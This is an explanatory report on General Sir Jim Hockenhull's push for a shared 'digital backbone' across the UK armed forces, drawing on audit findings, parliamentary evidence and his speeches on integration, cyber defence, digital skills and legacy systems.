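# General Sir Jim Hockenhull and the "digital backbone" for the UK armed forces

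## What the digital backbone is, and the programme Hockenhull inherited in 2022

General Sir Jim Hockenhull is a British Army officer who made his career in military intelligence. He was Chief of Defence Intelligence, head of the Ministry of Defence's intelligence organisation, from 2018 to 2022. In May 2022 he took over Strategic Command, which he led until March 2026. There he argued for a "digital backbone", meaning common networks, cloud services and shared data across the Royal Navy, the British Army and the Royal Air Force. Both the plan and the phrase predated him. The ministry had published the plan a year before he arrived and promised a working backbone by 2025. When he took over, auditors were already six months into a review of its progress.

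### Strategic Command and Defence Digital

Strategic Command, which became Cyber & Specialist Operations Command in September 2025, ran the capabilities that the three armed services share, including intelligence, cyber and IT. It included Defence Digital, an organisation of about 3,000 people that builds and runs the ministry's shared IT, networks and data services. Charles Forte, the ministry's Chief Information Officer, led Defence Digital. He reported to both the Commander of Strategic Command and the Second Permanent Secretary, a senior civil servant who was responsible for digital matters across defence.

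Hockenhull thus became one of two bosses of Forte, the man responsible for the backbone, but this gave him only limited control over it. *The Digital Strategy for Defence* (2022), a review by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, puts the ministry's spending on digital technology in 2021-22 at an estimated £4.4 billion. Forte directly controlled £2.7 billion of it. The single services and other parts of the ministry spent the remaining £1.7 billion through their own budgets and chief information officers. Forte could set common standards and half of these officers' appraisal objectives, but he could not direct their spending. Even within Defence Digital, he had to work with Strategic Command before moving resources around, and in 2021-22 his organisation had to help cover shortfalls elsewhere in the command. The head of Strategic Command could therefore protect Defence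 Digital's budget or draw on it, but he had to rely on persuasion with the single services.

### From sensor to effector

The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Strategy for Defence*, published in May 2021, defines the backbone as "a combination of people, process, data and technology". Its purpose is to connect sensors in one domain (sea, land, air, space or cyber) to platforms in another, through decision-makers, in real time. General Sir Nick Carter, then Chief of the Defence Staff, wrote of a backbone "into which all sensors, effectors and deciders will be plugged". Sensors detect things, deciders are the people who choose how to respond, and effectors are the weapons or other means of carrying out the response. Hockenhull's predecessor at Strategic Command, General Sir Patrick Sanders, used the term for the standardisation of networks, information exchanges and data. On either description,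 the forces achieve the backbone gradually rather than receive it as a finished product.

The Ministry of Defence's *Data Strategy for Defence*, a companion document from September 2021, gives a simpler example than a missile strike. A soldier's radio battery sends a warning that it is running low. The soldier's commander and a logistics team see the warning at once and order a replacement, which an uncrewed aircraft delivers. The battery is the sensor, the logistics team is the decider and the aircraft is the effector, and each layer of the backbone has a role in this chain.

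Networks carry the message from the radio across the Army's tactical communications, and perhaps by satellite, to a headquarters or a depot in Britain. Three large programmes covered these networks in 2022: one for battlefield communications on land, one for the Skynet military satellites, and one for the core network that joins fixed sites. The core network programme also included the gateways through which data pass between networks with different levels of security. Hockenhull's deputy, Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, described the backbone on 14 November 2022 at a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who follow up the auditors' work. Hockenhull was not a witness. In the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2022), Copinger-Symes likened the backbone to a "superhighway" that would carry threat data back and software updates forward to ships and aircraft. He also warned that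 links will sometimes fail, so forward units need fallback ways of working.

Cloud services let many systems draw storage and computing power from the same large data centres, instead of each keeping its records on its own server, so the decider's software can use data from all of them. Secrecy makes this harder for the armed forces. The ministry handles data at three classifications, Official, Secret and Above Secret, and the National Audit Office noted that it must often buy and maintain separate systems for each. A target's location may be Secret while the stock record for the ammunition is only Official, so the ministry needs cloud services at every level and controlled ways of passing data between them. In 2021 it admitted to gaps at all three levels. By the November 2022 hearing the lower-classification cloud was running, and the Army had recently moved 47 applications into it, for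 a saving of £7.5 million over five years. In 2023 the ministry set out a separate plan for cloud services, the Cloud Strategic Roadmap for Defence.

Shared data and standards are needed because a message is useless if the receiving system cannot read it. The Ministry of Defence's data strategy set six rules. Every set of data must have an accountable owner and follow common standards. Its keepers must curate it so that others can find it and combine it with their own, secure it from the moment of creation, use it where it brings most value, and keep it as an asset after the project that produced it has ended. A review of 100 defence systems had found that only 25% held data that other systems could discover automatically, with little manual work.

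The auditors' best example of the lack of common standards was the process for ordering basic goods such as boots. An order passed through 29 information systems and 23 people, and several of those systems existed only to re-route data or convert them into a format the next system could accept. If data about a target had to be converted in the same way, each conversion would delay them.

The last layer is people and processes. Somebody has to write compatibility into the requirement for a new radio or drone, fund it, and keep it when the budget tightens. The Ministry of Defence conceded in its digital strategy that project teams buying new systems had often failed to consider integration across domains, or had traded it away. Forte told MPs that new investments now had to comply with a common architecture and include money for updates throughout their lives. The people making decisions also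 have to know what the data can and cannot show. Copinger-Symes wanted almost everyone in defence, from private soldier to general, to have better digital skills by 2025.

Automation would replace the kind of manual work Copinger-Symes remembered from the Cold War, when a liaison officer would carry data across a headquarters on a piece of paper. He said the forces had plenty of workarounds if they had to fight that night, but every second saved would bring an advantage.

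### The diagnosis and the 2025 target

The Ministry of Defence was blunt about its own condition in 2021. It listed four faults:

- data sat in internal and contractual silos, hard to reach and hard to combine;
- the technology core was "too fragmented, fragile, insecure and obsolescent";
- the ministry lacked critical digital skills;
- its processes and culture belonged to the industrial age.

The first fault was partly "contractual". Forte explained at the hearing that the ministry had often outsourced its systems one at a time, so they were divided by supplier contract as well as by armed service. The second fault arose because the ministry had put off replacing ageing technology year after year to pay for other things.

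Laurence Lee, then Second Permanent Secretary, wrote in his foreword to the data strategy that "we are a data laggard" and added examples. An intelligence analyst was scrolling by hand through 500 gigabytes of captured enemy material in a spreadsheet. A pilot used a spreadsheet to work out where to drop high-altitude parachutists.

The ministry planned to have a single, secure backbone connecting sensors, effectors and deciders across military and business domains, and with partners, by 2025. By the same date it aimed to have a "Digital Foundry" of software and data specialists, who would build tools on top of the backbone, and a more skilled digital workforce. Its broader vision was that by 2030 users everywhere in defence could get the data they needed without barriers.

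The ministry planned to invest an additional £1.6 billion over ten years, but it published the strategy before it had all the money. The National Audit Office found a funding gap of £248 million in the first four years and a further gap of £260 million for the Foundry. Defence Digital considered the strategy affordable by March 2022, two months before Hockenhull took command, but it had balanced its ten-year budget partly by lowering cost forecasts by £190 million and partly by promising £160 million of extra efficiencies. In October 2022 the ministry's own cost analysts estimated that Defence Digital's equipment programmes would realistically cost £1.4 billion more over ten years than the project teams had estimated.

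Another reason for caution was that the ministry had identified insecure data, poor sharing and incompatible systems as far back as 2009, and its 2011 digital strategy already described information as a strategic asset. The 2021 strategy differed mainly in the support it had. The four most senior people in the ministry had made digital transformation a top priority, and all 16 chief information officers across defence told the auditors that they supported the strategy or were trying to align with it.

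### What auditors and MPs found

The National Audit Office published its review on 19 October 2022, using performance data mostly up to the end of June. It judged the strategy consistent with good practice, called the 2025 objectives "ambitious", and credited the ministry with better governance and office IT. Its main criticism was that Defence Digital's more than 90 projects and programmes had no overall delivery plan, only separate plans for individual strands of work. The ministry therefore could not readily show whether it was on track, or decide sensibly what to prioritise when something slipped.

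The ministry's whole digital estate comprised more than 2,000 applications and systems, serving 200,000 users. The ministry had no figure for how many of these systems were due for replacement. An internal audit in March 2022 had found no central strategy for legacy systems (old hardware or software that is costly to maintain, hard to secure or hard to connect) and no complete map of them. A 2019 estimate put the cost of updating or replacing legacy systems at £11.7 billion over ten years, 47% of Defence Digital's planned digital spending, but it left out part of the estate. Two of the ministry's three main inventory systems dated from the 1980s.

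Defence Digital's record on delivery was uneven. It met 76% of its most important project milestones in 2019-20, 57% in 2020-21 and 78% in 2021-22. In 2022 the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which assesses the government's major projects, published ratings for five of Defence Digital's large programmes. Three were amber and two were red, meaning that success appeared unachievable. Some chief information officers elsewhere in defence told the auditors that this history had undermined their trust and given them a reason to keep or build their own systems. This may be the most damaging finding in the review, because late shared services lead the Army, Navy and RAF to build separate systems, each of which is another silo for the backbone to reach.

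Skills were the other weak point. By June 2022 Defence Digital had hired 42 of the 151 people it wanted for high-priority technical roles, with 39 more on the way. It could not match private-sector salaries. About 60% of its staff worked at Corsham in Wiltshire, where recruitment was getting harder, and the highest routine security clearance took 211 working days on average. In November Forte told MPs that the number of recruits had reached 107 out of about 150, though he thought the ministry would need to double that within 18 months. David Williams, the Permanent Secretary, expected a shortage of skills to limit progress more than a shortage of money.

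Forte estimated at the hearing that about 80% of the effort was going into basic foundations and 20% into making use of data, and he wanted to reverse those proportions by 2025. One MP asked about Ajax, the Army's new armoured vehicle, whose sensors would collect data that other units could use. Morpheus, the project meant to open up the Army's radio system, was in trouble, and Forte said of moving Ajax's data across the battlefield, "We do not have a solution to that yet." Asked whether the ministry would meet its 2025 objectives, Lee said he very much hoped so and promised a single plan with measurable outcomes from 1 April 2023.

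The Public Accounts Committee's *The Defence digital strategy* followed on 3 February 2023. It reached six conclusions, which HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* of March 2023 reproduce alongside the ministry's responses. The committee found that the ministry had not yet transformed itself for modern warfare and still lacked a delivery plan. The ministry also had considerable difficulty recruiting specialists, was struggling with its largest digital programmes, and might be unable to afford some future digital work. The backbone is meant to let the armed forces share and exploit data with each other and with partners, and the sixth conclusion was that the ministry could not yet do this well enough.

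### The ministry's reply

The ministry accepted every recommendation. On culture and organisation, it cited Digital Exploitation for Defence, a programme it had started in July 2022 under the Second Permanent Secretary. The co-sponsor was the Commander of Strategic Command, a post Hockenhull had taken up within the previous two months. On data sharing, the ministry pointed to a new design authority in Strategic Command that would break down silos. It also repeated in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* that it would deliver the backbone by 2025.

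Lee's successor, Lincoln (2023), gave a fuller account on 31 August 2023 in *Letter to Meg Hillier MP, Chair of the Public Accounts Committee*. He reported that an integrated planning process now tracked the core programmes against targets, and that Defence Digital had met 93% of its significant customer milestones in 2022-23. Of the six major programmes he listed, five were amber and one, MODNet Evolve, was red. MODNet Evolve was to replace the ministry's single large contract for core IT and supply its future Secret systems.

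Lincoln offered little about the backbone itself that an outsider could check, citing a new architecture framework and more capacity in the Secret cloud but giving no figures for either. The only measure with a number and a target was the adoption of digital identity, a common way of establishing who a user is. Fifteen applications used it, and the ministry wanted 50 by 2025. Common identity is a precondition for sharing data, since systems have to verify who is requesting it. But 50 applications is a small part of an estate of more than 2,000, and the count does not measure whether a sensor's data can reach a decision-maker in another service, or how fast. The committee had asked the ministry to set out by April 2023 how it would measure progress on the backbone. The Ministry of Defence (2025) was still writing to the committee about that recommendation on 26 February 2025.

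## 2022 to 2023: the case for shared data and common standards

In late 2022, about six months into the job, Hockenhull gave The Economist an interview at his headquarters in Northwood. He said that his command had stepped in several times because one service had bought equipment, such as radios, that would not work with another's. Daftandbarmy, a member of the forum Army.ca, reposted the article, "Strategic Command wants to bind Britain's armed forces", in full.

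The article described a typical dispute in which the Army might want the cheapest drone or armoured vehicle, while Strategic Command would press it to buy the one that could connect to wider military networks. Hockenhull wanted to "wring absolute maximum value out of all of those assets" and accepted that this could cost more, saying that "integration isn't free".

The Army pays for the more expensive drone out of its own budget, but much of the benefit may go to a warship or an RAF squadron that receives the drone's pictures. An Army officer who picks the cheaper model is therefore spending the Army's money sensibly. Someone above the individual services has to either pay for the connection or insist on it.

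Hockenhull's best precedent for integration came from intelligence. A decade earlier, Defence Intelligence had only 500 analysts of its own. The RAF controlled geospatial intelligence, such as spy satellites, the Army ran human agents, and the services shared what they had through what he called "a sort of gentleman's agreement". Clashing priorities led to "incoherence" and duplication. By 2022 the ministry had centralised most of this work in an organisation of nearly 6,000 people. The precedent supports his case for integration, but the ministry had achieved it by moving people and capabilities under one commander, whereas the Army's radios and drones stayed in the Army's budget.

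The phrase "digital backbone" does not appear in the article. Hockenhull's own image for his command's work was "the metal straps around the barrel".

### From common data to productivity

Hockenhull used the phrase "digital backbone" once in his speech at the London arms fair DSEI on 12 September 2023 (Hockenhull, 2023, *Gen Jim Hockenhull DSEI 2023 Keynote*). He described it as something to develop "to enable a coherent system of systems". A system of systems is a set of separate systems, each useful alone, that can do more when they exchange information. He also rejected the idea that the forces were hollow or short of money. Defence would have a budget of more than £50 billion the following year, he said, and needed to become much more effective and efficient with it.

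He wanted this for capabilities that all the services need: command and control, surveillance, cyber operations, electronic warfare, air and missile defence, logistics and medical care. Air and missile defence is the clearest case. At the same show, Knighton (2023), speaking as head of the RAF, said in *Chief of the Air Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton DSEI* that protecting Britain would mean connecting sensors in space, on the ground, under the sea and in the air. Only then could the forces work out where an attack was coming from and act against it.

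Hockenhull said that common access to data underpinned everything else and would require "significant policy changes". More accurate data, he argued, would let people decide faster, on and off the battlefield. Live data would also increase availability, the share of equipment that is fit to use when a commander needs it. He had in mind "data twins", computer models that draw on data from the real things they represent. Staff could run thousands or millions of simulations on such a model before choosing what to do. A fleet manager, for example, might test several maintenance schedules before taking any aircraft out of service. Finally, productivity would rise, meaning that the same people, equipment and money would produce a more capable force, which Hockenhull contrasted with simply adding more units.

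He gave no figures for any of these gains and named no fleet that had achieved them. The most plausible claim is that shared data speeds up decisions, as the ministry's convoluted process for ordering boots suggests. The claim that it improves availability is weaker. A manager with better data can predict that a helicopter will soon need a gearbox, but the helicopter still can't fly if nobody has bought a spare.

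The ministry had some experience with digital twins. In June 2022, Air Marshal Edward Stringer, who ran joint force development at Strategic Command until 2021, described one in evidence for the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022). His team and a technology company had modelled a possible war-fighting area "out to the east". He called this project the core of the digital backbone, which was much narrower than the ministry's own definition. After a year, the Cabinet Office officials who approved contracts withdrew their permission, and the delay almost broke up the design team.

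Others doubted that more integration was always better. Knighton warned against treating integration "as though it were an end in itself", and wanted planners to start with the mission and train commanders to use whatever they built. Paul O'Neill had gone further in *UK Strategic Command's Strategy* (2021), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. He asked for "a stopping rule for integration", arguing that the forces might otherwise sacrifice conventional capabilities and numbers to pay for integration. Hockenhull had conceded the cost in 2022, but he set no such limit in his keynote.

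### What he asked of industry

The ministry cannot create common access to data alone, because its suppliers control many of the systems that hold the data. Hockenhull told the companies at DSEI that he needed them "to meet us halfway". He asked them to:

- avoid vendor lock-in, where a customer cannot change or connect a system without going back to the firm that sold it;
- stop locking down data, whether the ministry's or their own;
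- help to write the technical architecture and shared standards that would let different firms' products work together;
- work with one another across land, sea and air, and guarantee their support in wartime.

Knighton was franker than Hockenhull about why companies might refuse. He said large contractors make money by controlling an architecture and charging the ministry to adapt it, while newcomers make the customer dependent on their system and then charge by usage. He thought the government would have to reward speed and adaptability and offer longer relationships in return for open systems, but he admitted that long partnerships would make it harder to keep firms competing. Hockenhull suggested that companies could sell existing products more widely across defence, but he did not say how contracts would change.

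The services had also been building separate systems. Knighton listed the Navy's Storm Cloud, the Army's Odyssey and the RAF's Nexus, a "combat cloud" with more than 300 users that could connect information from any source. He accepted that the three did different things but said defence needed one common system.

### The Integration Design Authority

The Integration Design Authority was responsible for preventing this kind of divergence. Hockenhull wrote about the team in the September 2023 issue of *Desider*, the magazine of Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's procurement arm. He said that Strategic Command had set it up "around 18 months ago", which places its creation shortly before he took command. The team launched publicly at DSEI.

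The Authority's first job was to draw up a blueprint for common systems. For each kind of equipment, it would set information exchange requirements, meaning what data the equipment must send and receive, along with the standards and protocols for doing so. It would then advise individual projects and check their requirements against the blueprint. This work, which UK Strategic Command's *The launch of the Integration Design Authority* (2023) called "Integration as a Service", would support the board that oversees the design of the whole force. Major General Robin Anderton-Brown, whose directorate was responsible for capability, said the team would judge value by results across defence and not only through "a narrow financial lens".

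One example of such a purchase is CRENIC, a programme meant to protect deployed troops from bombs set off by remote control. The threat keeps changing, so the equipment relies on software that can change too. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Integrated Procurement Model* (2024), the project team brought companies in early, developed open technical standards with them, and used commercial terms that rewarded cooperation. More than 70 suppliers were taking part by February 2024, many of them small firms. Open standards let a new firm design a component that fits without the original supplier's permission. The ministry expected related projects and allies to benefit from the same standards.

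If the Authority worked as intended, an Army team buying drones would likewise learn at the outset what data the drones had to exchange and in what form, and would write this into the requirement before asking for bids. The Authority would check the requirement while it was still easy to change.

But CRENIC was Strategic Command's own programme, so the command did not have to persuade another service to put integration ahead of its other priorities. The ministry also did not credit the Authority with the programme's success. CRENIC is good evidence that open standards can attract suppliers, but it gives little indication of whether the Army or Navy would accept standards set by others.

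In Desider, Hockenhull argued that new capabilities should be "integrated by design" because he could not think of anything defence bought that did not depend on other platforms. He did not mention the backbone. He said his command's job was to "advocate and enable" connections across defence and to "drive, partner and support" other organisations. He added that the choice of verbs was important, and he did not use "direct".

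### Responsibility without authority

The Economist had already pointed out that Hockenhull, who was in charge of working out how British forces should fight in future, could not force the services to make radical changes to their equipment, exercises and plans to match.

The cause was how the ministry distributed its money. In 2011 Lord Levene reviewed the ministry's management and recommended giving the service chiefs more control over their budgets, so that they would take responsibility for their spending. His review also led to the joint command that became Strategic Command. When the ministry announced the new name in 2019, Andrew Curtis, a retired air commodore, predicted in RUSI's *Joint Forces Command to Become Strategic Command* that the service chiefs were unlikely to give its commander any of their authority willingly. Two years later O'Neill found that the command still had too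 little control over budgets, procurement, people and processes to do what its strategy promised.

Stringer's criticism was the harshest. He told the Lords that an integrated force needed to pull together, while the Levene system was "centrifugal" because it sent money out to the services and Strategic Command very early, in the hope that their forces would fit together. He said the head of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had seen his organisation do the same work four times, at four times the expense. On data, he described a "Knowledge is power" culture across government, even within departments. In a 2022 paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, he called on the ministry to reverse much of the Levene reforms and create a Military Strategic Headquarters to direct all four commands.

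He also argued, in The Economist's account, that Strategic Command had lost its influence in head office because its functions had moved to the edge of London. A new office answering directly to the defence secretary had taken over some of the thinking about future war that the command was supposed to do. Stringer had a stake in this, because head office had left his organisation on the margins of the government's 2021 defence review, and he joked to the peers that his evidence might come across as therapy. But five of the seven four-star officers in the British forces had a background in Strategic Command, and O'Neill noted that the command was better represented on the committees that approve requirements and investments.

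So the claim that the command lacked authority is much stronger than the claim that it lacked influence, which is open to dispute, and it does not depend on Stringer. Even the command's own speaker programme for DSEI, *Sharpening Defence's Edge*, included a talk on how to drive integration "in a Delegated Levene model".

A standards team can prevent some incompatible purchases by setting clear requirements at the start. These purchases happen because a project team does not know what its equipment has to connect to, or finds out after signing the contract. Clear requirements would not stop a service from knowingly buying an incompatible radio because it is cheaper.

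In September 2023 RUSI held a workshop for defence companies and ministry representatives on what the Authority could realistically do. Kaushal reported the results in 2024 in *First Steps Towards Realising Integration as a Service*. The participants found few cases of successful top-down integration. Britain's Network Enabled Capability programme in the 2000s had not involved the services in deciding what it was for. When the services had to choose between its projects and their own priorities, they often cut the projects back or adopted them only in part. A US Navy programme had succeeded, but it was run within a single service's chain of command and was so secret that few people could object.

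Kaushal therefore suggested that the Authority, which had no budgetary power, should offer a "market" of standards for the services to choose from. Each standard would involve a trade-off between working over many kinds of network, sending data quickly and keeping it secure, since a system can typically have at most two of the three. A reconnaissance unit that expects the enemy to disrupt its communications might accept slower messages in exchange for security and a choice of networks.

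The workshop advised starting with problems that no service owned. If an Army missile battery, an RAF fighter and a warship could all intercept the same target, each would need to know where the others were and what they had available. A shared format for that information would not threaten any existing programme and would save each service from inventing its own. This approach is sensible for standards that are cheap to adopt. For expensive ones, Kaushal looked to the finance and military capability staff in head office, who could use the Authority's advice to insert requirements into individual programmes.

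The government then strengthened the Authority's role. On 28 February 2024 James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, told the House of Commons that if a proposal lacked a plan for data integration, or for the supporting equipment it needed, "the proposal will be sent back" (Cartlidge, 2024, *Defence Procurement Minister oral statement on the Integrated Procurement Model*). The Authority would begin this oversight in April. Cartlidge also said he considered delegated budgets the most significant weakness in the whole system, because they made it hard to set priorities and left the services competing to get their programmes on contract first.

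The power to return a proposal answers part of Stringer's criticism, since a service could no longer ignore integration. Its strength would depend on whether ministers and head office backed the Authority when a service chief objected. In its policy paper of the same day, the ministry described the Authority's role more mildly, as "advice and assurance", which it expected to be fully operational only by the end of 2025. Knighton had said at the launch that the Authority would not decide the balance of investment, so it could insist on a plan for connecting a drone but could not move money to pay for the connection. Those spending decisions would be made under a separate, defence-wide approach, which the ministry expected to have ready for the next Spending Review.

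Existing programmes would also carry on under their old arrangements for contractual reasons. These included Ajax and Morpheus, the Army vehicle and radio projects whose data problems had worried MPs in 2022.

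## 2024 to early 2025: skills, exposed networks and outdated systems

Common standards are of limited use if the forces cannot protect their connected networks or find people to run them. Hockenhull addressed both problems in a speech at RUSI on 15 February 2024, two weeks before Cartlidge announced the Integration Design Authority's new role. The speech covered cyber operations and electronic warfare, the use of radio waves to jam, deceive or locate an enemy. In the published text, *Leading the cyber and electromagnetic domain*, he said his command had to protect and support 230,000 users, half a million devices, 1,300 sites around the world and more than 30 simultaneous operations.

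He did not use the phrase "digital backbone", and others in his command used "backbone" loosely. Two months earlier, Brigadier Richard Carter of Defence Digital had told Strategic Command (2023) that Defence Digital itself was "the backbone", and that email and command systems for those 230,000 users would suffer badly without it.

### Connection and exposure

In military use, Hockenhull said, cyber affects "every platform, every sensor, every weapon system, every radio", which creates both vulnerability and opportunity. A frigate that receives data from an RAF aircraft, for example, may be able to engage a missile still below the horizon of the ship's own radar. But the data link is also a possible way in for an attacker. An attacker who breaks into a connected radio, unlike an isolated one, may be able to steal other units' data or feed them a false position. The crew will also come to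 rely on the link, so they lose more when an enemy jams it.

His evidence on jamming came from Ukraine, where Russia had about one significant piece of electronic warfare equipment for every 10 kilometres of front. He cited RUSI research that some 10,000 drones a month were failing in those conditions. Missiles and guided munitions were also going astray. Britain had moved away from electronic warfare during 20 years of campaigning in Iraq and Afghanistan. Without effective protection, he said, "uncrewed systems become worthless". This makes it more expensive to follow his 2022 argument for buying drones that can connect to wider networks, because those drones must also keep working when jammed.

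Hockenhull gave two figures for attacks on defence networks, but they are not comparable enough to show whether attacks fell. In 2023 he told DSEI that there had been more than 6 million in the previous year. He did not define an attack, but a count of that size probably includes the automated scans that any large network constantly receives. In *General Sir Jim Hockenhull's DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech*, Hockenhull (2025) spoke of more than 90,000 in two years. That figure covered only attempts by "Russian speaking actors" to penetrate the ministry's systems, and only those that the defenders had caught.

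Other sources described the 90,000 attacks differently. *Armed Forces Recruitment* (UK Parliament, 2025), a government written statement of 6 February 2025, called them "sub-threshold" attacks, meaning hostile acts short of war. In May 2025 Classic FM reported that the ministry associated them with hostile states. These descriptions do not quite match, since Russian-speaking attackers may be ordinary criminals and some hostile states are not Russian-speaking. The total had doubled from the previous two years, partly because the military had become better at spotting attempts.

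Sources also differed on the period covered by the figure of 90,000. The Ministry of Defence's *First fast-track cyber defenders now protecting UK from daily digital threats* (2025) gave it as an annual figure, while Louise Sandher-Jones, the minister at the event it described, spoke of two years in Forces News' *Vital work unseen, but not unfelt*. Two years is more likely to be right, because it matches the original statement to Parliament. A count of attempts is weak evidence of how well the networks withstand them, and Janes reported a blunter warning about that resilience in late 2025.

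### Secrecy as a barrier

Some of the barriers to integration lay in Hockenhull's own field. "We tend to do our cyber and electromagnetic work in compartments", he said, meaning that only a small group of people is allowed to know about a particular capability. Faster networks and common data formats do not help a planner who lacks permission to see the information. For example, an air commander planning a strike past a radar might not know that a cyber team could disable it, or might not be sure that the team would be ready at the right time, and so would rely on more aircraft instead. Hockenhull warned that without such assurance commanders would always add cyber operations "at the last moment".

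Hockenhull gave one good reason for the secrecy in The Record's *Britain's next war won't be an away game*, a 2026 interview after he had left the Army. Cyber operations often exploit a flaw in the adversary's system, and an adversary who learns of the flaw will almost certainly close it. Compartments also limit how much an intruder or disloyal insider can reach. In 2024 Hockenhull wanted to "burn that down to provide greater integration", but he did not say which commanders should get access to what.

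### The "battle for digital talent"

People and skills worried Hockenhull most. He called the competition for digital talent the first battle of the next war and said, "I would assess at the moment that we are losing that battle." The whole country was short of people with the right skills, and only some of them would consider the forces or the civil service. The Stack reported in October 2024 that the National Audit Office had counted 116 skills "pinch points" rated significant or worse across defence, with digital and cyber among the priority areas in difficulty.

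Hockenhull did not think that better advertising would be enough. He wanted a different kind of career:

- the ministry would sponsor sixth-form students, mostly in science and technology, and then offer them a degree through an apprenticeship while they served;
- recruits would do their cyber training first, and only afterwards would a "sorting hat" place them in the Army, Navy, RAF or civil service;
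- pay would depend on skill instead of rank or grade;
- most would leave for industry by the age of 25, join the reserves, and be free to come back later at a higher rank.

The last of these departs furthest from military custom, since the forces normally promote their senior officers from within. Hockenhull could picture someone from business becoming a senior cyber commander, though not taking over an armoured brigade. If few of the leavers return, the ministry will have paid to train staff for other employers. Hockenhull reasonably regarded that as a benefit to the country's technology industry, but it would not fill posts at Corsham.

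Three weeks later Strategic Command held a digital skills day at its Northwood headquarters for people from across the forces and the civil service. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Digital Skills* (2024), they practised defending networks and tried flight and boat simulators. Microsoft UK had promised the year before to help train thousands of military and civilian staff. The ministry did not report how many had completed that training, so the day is evidence of little more than interest in the problem.

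### What became of the bursaries

The sixth-form sponsorship was already under way. At DSEI in 2023 Hockenhull had announced a pilot of 100 bursaries in Lancashire, with "ambitious plans to scale this effort into the thousands". He chose the county because the National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations, was moving to Samlesbury, near Preston. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, lists the pilot contract at £228,650, just under £2,300 a student. Blackburn College, one of four colleges involved, promised successful applicants two years' funding, a high-performance laptop and mentoring.

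Hockenhull met some of the students in November 2024. In the Ministry of Defence's *Meeting the cyber workforce of the future*, he still called the battle for talent "the greatest challenge we face", though he was now optimistic about the future workforce. The first 100 students completed the programme by April 2025, and in October the ministry announced an expansion to 500 places at ten colleges.

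The figure of 500 is a running total. In *Armed Forces*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Pollard (2026) listed intakes of 100, 115 and 285, all in Lancashire. The Ministry of Defence's *500 students now learning latest digital and cyber defence skills*, from the same month, counted the first 100 as current students although they had already graduated. So about 400 were studying in January 2026. Numbers have grown since the pilot but are still far from thousands.

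It is harder to tell whether the bursaries produce recruits. The ministry said that 25% of participants had applied for its science and technology programmes. It had given the same percentage three months earlier in *Major expansion of Digital & Cyber Bursary scheme in Lancashire*, so the number of applicants is unclear. The ministry did not say in either announcement how many applicants had won a place. The students were 16 to 18 when they joined, so it may be several years before anyone can judge the scheme by the people it brings into defence.

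### Direct entry

A second scheme, Cyber Direct Entry, put recruits into cyber jobs much sooner. Hockenhull told The Record that under the traditional system, an Army recruit could spend four to seven years in training and a first posting before reaching the cyber work that had attracted them. The new scheme, which the ministry launched in February 2025, cut basic training from ten weeks to about one month, followed by three months of specialist training at the Defence Cyber Academy in Shrivenham.

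Cyber recruits started on more than £40,000 and could earn up to £25,000 more in skills pay, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber direct entry scheme*. They did not have to handle weapons or serve in dangerous places. Forces News' *The hunt for the next Alan Turing* (2025) reported that they began as corporals in the RAF or leading hands in the Navy and had to serve at least three years after training.

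This was only part of what Hockenhull had asked for. Skills pay was added to an ordinary military salary, so pay still depended partly on rank. Applicants also had to choose a service at the start and do their basic training before their cyber training, which left no role for the "sorting hat".

Accounts differ on the size of the first intake. Hockenhull recalled in 2026 that it had about 40 people and that only one dropped out, far below normal military attrition. The Record reported that the original goal was up to 50 recruits by the end of 2025. The Royal Navy (2025) put 14 recruits through basic training that August. When the group graduated in November, the Ministry of Defence gave the number of graduates as both "more than 30" and "around 30", while Forces News counted 26, all of them men.

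An intake of 40 with one dropout should have produced 39 graduates. Some recruits may have finished later, or Hockenhull may have remembered the figures as better than they were. The low dropout rate rests on his word. The scheme was small by any of these counts, and the ministry offered just over 30 places for 2026, when the Army was due to join.

The scheme also met resistance. Forces News reported that some people asked why the forces did not already have these skills and worried about lower standards. Hockenhull said that traditionalists had "a big sausage machine to run" and found that easier with less variation. But the command had created separate career management for cyber operators, which should matter more in the long run than one small intake. The graduates went on to defend networks and conduct cyber operations. The scheme did little to supply the engineers the backbone also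 needs to move data and replace old software.

### Outdated systems

Hockenhull said very little in public about that older software. He did not mention legacy systems by name in his speeches of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and appears not to have done so in any other published statement. The closest he came was a 2025 remark about "currently fragmented" targeting and command systems, which concerns how well they connect rather than their age.

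The diagnosis came instead from Defence Digital, then part of Hockenhull's command. Mivy James, who became the ministry's chief technology officer in February 2024, described the problem a year later in *Reflections on my first year in UK Defence* (2025). She compared obsolescence to an unwanted party guest whom nobody wants to talk about, and wrote that it tied up money and effort in "full-stack silos and point-to-point integrations".

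A full-stack silo is a system with its own servers, storage, software and often its own login system. Ten such systems mean ten sets of equipment to maintain and secure, even if most of them do similar work. To share data between them, engineers have to build point-to-point links, which are custom connections between two particular systems.

These links multiply quickly. If each of ten systems exchanged data directly with every other, engineers would need to build 45 links, and an eleventh system would require ten more. Real organisations rarely connect every pair, but they face the same problem on a smaller scale. With a shared interface, each system needs one connection that any authorised system can use. James wanted the backbone to work this way, through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are published rules for how one program requests data from another.

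Custom links also make old systems harder to remove. Replacing a stores database from the 1980s may break every connection that engineers have built to it, so its owner has a reason to keep it for another year and pay for specialist support, which leaves less money for the replacement. James hoped to free what she called "sunk costs". Money already spent can't be recovered, but the ministry could save what it still spends on support and duplicate equipment.

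The government had begun to rate its worst legacy systems. Cartlidge (2023), in *Ministry of Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, said that the ministry had 11 "red-rated" legacy systems. According to Computing's *MoD cybersecurity worst in Whitehall, figures reveal*, red meant a critical level of risk, with a significant likelihood of failure and potentially severe effects. The ministry had almost a third of the 34 red-rated systems across government, and the next highest department had six. The headline goes too far, because the count isn't adjusted for the size of each department's estate and the rating covers more than security. The figure of 11 is also a poor guide to the amount of old technology in defence, because the ministry was assessing only its critical systems.

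In a second answer under the same title, Cartlidge (2024) said that seven of the 11 systems had fully funded repair plans in February 2024 and two had partial funding. The remaining two had plans by May, but he did not say whether these were funded.

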